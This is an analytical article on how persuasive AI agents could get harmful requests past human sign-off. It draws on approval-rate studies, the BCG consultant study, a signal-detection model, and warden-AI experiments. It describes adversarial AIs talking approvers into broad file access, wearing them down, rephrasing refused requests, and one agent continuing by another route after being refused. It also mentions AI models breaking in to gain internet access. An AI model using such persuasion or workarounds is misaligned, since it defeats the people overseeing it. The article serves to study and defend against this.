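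A successful attempt would be even harder to notice, because someone who has been persuaded has no reason to complain. This has already happened with human attackers. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a machine he was testing took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a back door in XZ Utils, a compression program that many Linux systems include. The program's maintainer had been talked into sharing control over releases with a volunteer, who then added the back door. The volunteer, whose real identity remains unknown, had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust. The public knows about this because Freund investigated the delay.

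Suppose, using invented figures, that AI agents press 20 maintainers and four give in. If half of refusals and a tenth of approvals become public, the public would hear of eight refusals (16 × 0.5) and 0.4 approvals (4 × 0.1) on average. The success rate among known cases would be about 5%, a quarter of the true 20%, and there would be a 66% chance that no success became public (0.9^4). In the AI-box games, successes are probably overrepresented instead, because a release makes a better story than a refusal.

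Some successes would eventually be discovered. Malicious code that steals from thousands of users tends to attract attention, and investigators can then trace it to whoever approved it. It is much harder to discover that an AI's explanation led someone to approve a slightly too broad permission, or to drop a check that would have caught a problem. If something went wrong later, the organisation would probably record it as the approver's mistake. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that there are none, though this doesn't show that hidden successes exist.

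Deliberate searches could help, but they find only what they are designed to detect. AISI said it was auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that it might have missed. After its models' break-ins, Anthropic scanned a large set of its own transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and used Claude to review 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. Scanning for internet access is a sensible way to find hacking, but it could miss a model that persuaded a colleague in an ordinary conversation inside the company.

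Because there is so little evidence, specialists' estimates rest mostly on judgement. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) surveyed eight researchers, who disagreed about where persuasion most threatens human control.

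## How well does human sign-off hold up against a persuasive AI?

Hardly anyone will ever decide whether to release a confined AI, but many people already approve an AI's requests at work. They can't decide in advance to refuse everything, because most of the requests deserve approval. An approver can let a harmful request through because she never examined it, or because she examined it and the AI convinced her it was harmless. Only the second is persuasion, but a log that records "approved" looks the same in both cases.

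### Approving without reading

Some of the best figures on human sign-off come from Claude Code, a tool in which an AI agent writes and runs programs for its user. It can ask permission before running a command, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%.

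A high approval rate doesn't prove that approvers are failing. If ten requests in 1,000 are harmful, a perfect approver approves 99% of them, and someone who clicks "yes" without looking approves 100%. To tell them apart, somebody has to plant harmful requests and count how many each one approves.

Anthropic tested human sign-off with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, an automated check that Anthropic offers in place of the prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

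Nobody argued with the testers. The dangerous command appeared where they expected a routine one, and they approved it because they weren't paying attention or didn't understand it. About 17% refused early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that approving had become a habit. But tiredness can't be the main problem, because even fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six.

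Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and the testers had no files of their own to lose. Developers may take more care with real projects. They reject 39% of the plans the tool presents before starting a piece of work. Rejecting a plan may only mean that the user wants the job done differently, but it requires reading the plan.

Many users have largely stopped approving individual actions. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off approval prompts or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and people's files, and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were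 approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt left out information the user needed. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

People often approve actions that go too far even when the actions are clearly described. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked for, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The software described each action in plain words and didn't recommend approval. The 34 people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

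Participants were most lenient when an action seemed helpful. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some participants may have been glad of the call, so not all of these approvals were necessarily mistakes.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. After one interviewee turned down several requests, the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set.

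Persuasion matters when an approver reads the request, has doubts and asks questions. If the approver isn't reading, an AI can get a harmful request approved without being persuasive.

### Checking an answer by questioning the AI

The obvious response to a doubtful request is to ask the AI to justify it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which researchers at MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick watched 72 Boston Consulting Group employees do something similar. The consultants used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

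When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to defend it with more statistics and analysis. If the consultant pressed further, its replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept the same conclusion. If the questioning continued, GPT-4 used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and attempts at rapport. It could tell a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" without changing its recommendation. Kate Kellogg, one of the researchers, said that people's attempts to check the answers triggered the persuasion.

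An approver learns little from challenging a model that defends wrong answers as strongly as right ones, or one that backs down at every objection. She learns more by asking for something she can check independently, such as the figures behind the recommendation.

It is much less clear how often the consultants gave in. Walsh describes how the model's replies changed but gives no figure for how many people accepted a bad recommendation because of them. Measuring that would require a comparison group whose AI answered questions neutrally. Steven Randazzo, another of the researchers, said that a person may accept the output because the AI has persuaded them or because they are "simply beaten down enough". The second reason is closer to the reluctant obedience in Milgram's experiments.

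Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, objects that the AI in the study was old and doubts that the investment task had a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 may only have been defending a reasonable choice, as a business student might. The researchers, however, say that GPT-4 pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong. The model's age is a weaker objection, since newer models are more persuasive in opinion experiments. But whether they persist like this depends on how their developers train them as well as on their ability.

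Stackpole (2026), describing the same research for Harvard Business Review, gives the number of consultants as 244. If the 72 were those who tried to check the model's answers, about seven in ten didn't try, at least within the chat.

### What a loss of judgement costs

The effect of persuasion on an approver depends on whether it makes her less careful or less able to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. Signal-detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, measures the two effects separately.

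In a simple model, each request leaves the approver with some degree of suspicion, and she refuses everything above a threshold. Suspicion levels for legitimate requests form a bell curve, and those for harmful requests form a curve of the same width with a higher average. Psychologists call the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). At a d′ of zero, harmful requests look just as suspicious as legitimate ones.

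Suppose she receives 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. She catches eight of the ten and refuses about 50 of the 990 legitimate ones.

1. She refuses 5% of legitimate requests, so her threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above the average legitimate request.
2. She refuses 80% of harmful requests, so the same threshold must be 0.842 standard deviations below the average harmful request.
3. The distance between the two averages is therefore 1.645 + 0.842 ≈ 2.49, which is her d′.

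Now suppose the AI writes persuasive justifications that make the average harmful request look one standard deviation less suspicious. Her d′ falls to 1.49. If she keeps the same threshold, she still refuses 5% of legitimate requests, but the average harmful request now falls just below the threshold, so she catches only 44% of them, or about four of the ten. She would have trouble noticing the change, because her total refusals fall only from about 58 to about 54.

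To catch eight harmful requests again, she has to lower her threshold to 0.842 standard deviations below their new average. That is only about 0.645 standard deviations above the average for legitimate requests. About 26% of legitimate requests look more suspicious than the new threshold, so she would have to refuse about 257 of them.

The damage would be easier to repair if the AI made every request look one standard deviation better, including the legitimate ones. The gatekeeper would catch the same four harmful requests, but her d′ would still be 2.49, so she could return to her original results by being stricter.

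| Situation | d′ | Harmful requests caught (of 10) | Legitimate requests refused (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 2.49 | 8 | 50 |
| Persuasion for harmful requests, same threshold | 1.49 | 4 | 50 |
| Persuasion for harmful requests, stricter threshold | 1.49 | 8 | 257 |
| Persuasion for every request, same threshold | 2.49 | 4 | 4 |

An organisation could tell these situations apart only by counting both kinds of mistake. An AI with a hidden goal seems more likely to cause the more serious kind of damage, because legitimate requests need less persuasion.

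These figures are invented, and the example assumes a good approver. In Yan's experiment, the people who decided on every action had a d′ of about 1.8, calculated the same way, although nobody was trying to persuade them. The comparison is loose because buying an unrequested lounge pass is not a disaster.

The example also assumes that she reads every request. If she read only three in ten and approved the rest unseen, she would catch 2.4 harmful requests on average without persuasion and 1.3 with it, so she would lose about one catch to persuasion instead of nearly four. Someone who reads everything but can be persuaded catches 4.4, which is still more than the 2.4 caught by someone who reads three in ten and can't be persuaded. An organisation whose approvers behave like Anthropic's testers should therefore worry first about approvers not reading requests, and then about persuasion.

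### A second AI that warns the approver

The warden experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues is the most direct test of a defence against persuasion. Warnings from a second AI, the warden, cut an adversarial assistant's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4% in chats of 9 to 11 turns. The adversary was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model.

After each message from the assistant, the warden either stayed silent or sent the participant a note that the adversary couldn't see. The warden couldn't block anything. In the file-access scenario, the adversary asked yes-or-no questions that led towards access to the participant's whole home directory. In one note, the warden pointed out that a website project didn't need such broad access.

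| Decision | Change in adversary's success with a warden (pp) | Change when the adversary had a personal profile (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Which fund to invest in | −45 | +3.7 |
| How much file access to give | −39 | −0.2 |
| Which strategy to pitch | −38 | +20.1 |
| Whom to hire | −19 (not significant) | −18.8 |

Each result in the table compares fairly small groups, with about 30 people per scenario facing an adversary with a warden and about 30 facing one without. In one of each participant's two adversarial conversations, the AI also had their personality scores and their answers to questions about programming, chatbots and investing. Having this information made no significant difference in any scenario. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect, but the result fits the very small effect of personal information in Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger experiments.

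When the assistant was honest, the warden made results 8.6 points worse, mostly because it treated ordinary advice as manipulation. In the hiring scenario, it often flagged discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment scenario, an honest assistant recommended the fund with the best expected return, and the warden sometimes described this as pressure, which reinforced the worries of people nervous about losses.

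The warden seems to have improved people's judgement as well as making them warier. The fall from 65.4% to 30.4% is a shift of 0.91 standard deviations on a bell curve. If honest assistants had succeeded 90% of the time without a warden (an invented figure), a fall of 8.6 points would be a shift of 0.39. Wariness alone would have shifted both equally. The difference, about 0.5, is the gain in d′, which would restore about half of what the approver in the example lost.

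Half of the assistants in the experiment were adversarial, which makes a warden's trade-off look better than it would be in most workplaces. If the same percentages held for 1,000 requests with ten harmful ones, the warden would stop 3.5 more harmful requests (35% of 10) but lose 85 more legitimate ones (8.6% of 990), or about 24 for each harmful request stopped. The loss might be smaller, because some of those 85 requests might end in a compromise rather than a refusal.

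These percentages probably don't transfer well to the workplace, because the participants were paid volunteers with little at stake. An employee who could lose her job over a bad approval might resist more on her own, so a warden would help less, but she might also follow its advice more carefully.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which language models played the approvers as well. In one of the 14 scenarios, a confined AI asked its safety operator for unrestricted internet access. Overall, adversaries succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden. Wardens no more capable than the model they protected reduced this to 13.5%, and wardens as capable as the adversary reduced it to 10.8%. If the less capable wardens helped human approvers in the same way, that would matter a great deal, because anyone guarding against the most capable AI in the world would have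 to rely on a weaker one.

In the simulations, warnings that explained what was wrong worked much better than a bare notice of risk. The adversary's success rate was 23 points higher with the bare notice. Telling the approver to be sceptical, without using a warden, was competitive but less effective than the better wardens. The simulated approvers obeyed the warden far more closely than people did. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend using the simulations to compare wardens, not to estimate how easily people give way.

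A warden also persuades the approver. Participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5, although it wrongly accused some honest assistants. An approver who does whatever the warden suggests is letting another AI make the decision.

### Evidence that the AI hasn't shaped

The warden in these experiments read everything the adversary wrote, so a more capable adversary might persuade the warden too. Anthropic designed auto mode to avoid this problem. The automated check sees the user's instructions and the actions the agent tries to take, but not the agent's explanations or the content it has read. Anthropic says it removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the check into a bad decision.

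Anthropic also tested the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The check did worse when it could also read the agent's messages and the material the agent had gathered. Without them, it still let 17% of those actions through, usually because it took something the user had said as permission for more than the user meant. The set is small, but the result is direct evidence that an approver can judge better without hearing the case for the request.

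The approver in that test was a machine, and the same idea is still mostly untested on humans. The BCG researchers advise people to check an AI's claims outside the chat, as someone did with the code from UK AISI's agent. A controlled test would be simple to design. Half the approvers would see only the requested action and its effects, the other half would also read the AI's justification, and some requests would be harmful.

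Approvers who don't read the AI's case still need to know what the action does. Current prompts often don't make this clear, as with setup.py. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts show whether an action can be undone, and that irreversible actions carry stronger warnings or need extra confirmation. This is a recommendation rather than a tested result.

Some legitimate requests also make sense only with an explanation. An agent that asks to delete a database may be cleaning up a copy it made an hour earlier, and an approver who doesn't know this will refuse. As a compromise, she can look at the action first, decide what would make it acceptable, and then read the AI's explanation only to find a claim she can check.

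### Shorter, slower messages

Limiting the AI's length and speed removed its lead over champion debaters, but people in that experiment were giving opinions on public policy, not approving anything. There is reason to expect such limits to help with sign-off too, because the AI in the BCG study also responded to criticism with large amounts of material. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes it giving consultants so much data and analysis they hadn't requested that it overwhelmed them and convinced them to override their own judgement.

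Limiting the length of an AI's request would help only if it shortened the argument without removing the facts. Permission prompts are already short, and Anthropic's testers still approved dangerous actions. An organisation could cap the AI's justification at a few sentences and have software, rather than the AI, list which files the action would change and whether anyone could restore them.

Limiting the number of requests might matter as much as limiting their length, since an agent that can rephrase a refused request gets another chance. In Claude Code, auto mode stops after its automated check refuses three requests in a row, or 20 in a session, and hands the decision to the user. This keeps the agent from retrying indefinitely against the automated check, but the user may be easier to wear down than the software.

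### Fewer decisions and firmer rules

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) used a simulation to test whether sending fewer prompts helps when approvers stop reading because they get too many. It concluded that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter, though the result depends on assumptions about how fast people tire.

In Yan's test with real people, one group of 35 set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it, or have the assistant ask each time. The group received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with 59.6% among people who decided on every action.

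People who set rules for the assistant blocked less overall than people without rules, so the rules didn't protect them as one might expect. The main reason is that they didn't commit themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved 66.8% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40.3% for people without rules. Some of that gap arises because anyone who had forbidden a kind of action never saw prompts about it, which left a more lenient group answering them. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, so the comparison isn't fully random.

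Participants set a firm "never" rule only 16 times, but those rules stopped all 31 of the excessive actions they covered. An AI can't argue its way past such a rule because the approver never sees its argument, so she is in effect a determined gatekeeper for that kind of request. The rule also stops any good request of that kind, which is why people seem reluctant to choose it. It suits actions that an AI almost never needs to take, such as copying passwords to an outside server.

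### Time to consult other people

A gatekeeper in the AI-box game can't consult anyone, but an approver in an organisation usually can. Consultation is popular with critics of the game but has hardly been tested directly against an AI. Some indirect evidence supports it. The opinions people formed in conversation with an AI had mostly faded after a month, and Milgram's participants were far more likely to stop when two others refused beside them.

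How much a second approver helps depends on whether he also reads the AI's case. The approver whose d′ has fallen to 1.49 catches 44% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of legitimate ones. She could pass everything she approves to a colleague with the same threshold, who could also refuse it.

If the AI's justification never reaches him, his d′ is still 2.49 and he catches 80% of the harmful requests he sees. Assuming that their mistakes are independent, the share of harmful requests that gets past both is

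0.56 × 0.20 ≈ 11%.

Together they catch about nine of the ten and refuse about 97 legitimate requests, whereas she alone would have to refuse 257 to catch eight.

If the justification works as well on the colleague as it did on the approver, about 32% of bad requests get past both (0.56 × 0.56). Together they catch about seven, again with about 97 wrongful refusals. That may be optimistic, because two people who read the same convincing argument will tend to make the same mistake. In the worst case, he approves everything she approves and the second review catches nothing more. So the colleague should start from the action and the evidence, and the approver shouldn't forward the AI's explanation or tell him how convincing she found it.

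Having two people review 1,000 requests would take nearly twice as much work, and a second reviewer who knows that someone has already approved a request may not read it carefully either. It makes more sense to reserve a second review for requests whose effects nobody could reverse. Anthropic makes a similar exception for its own product, recommending that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
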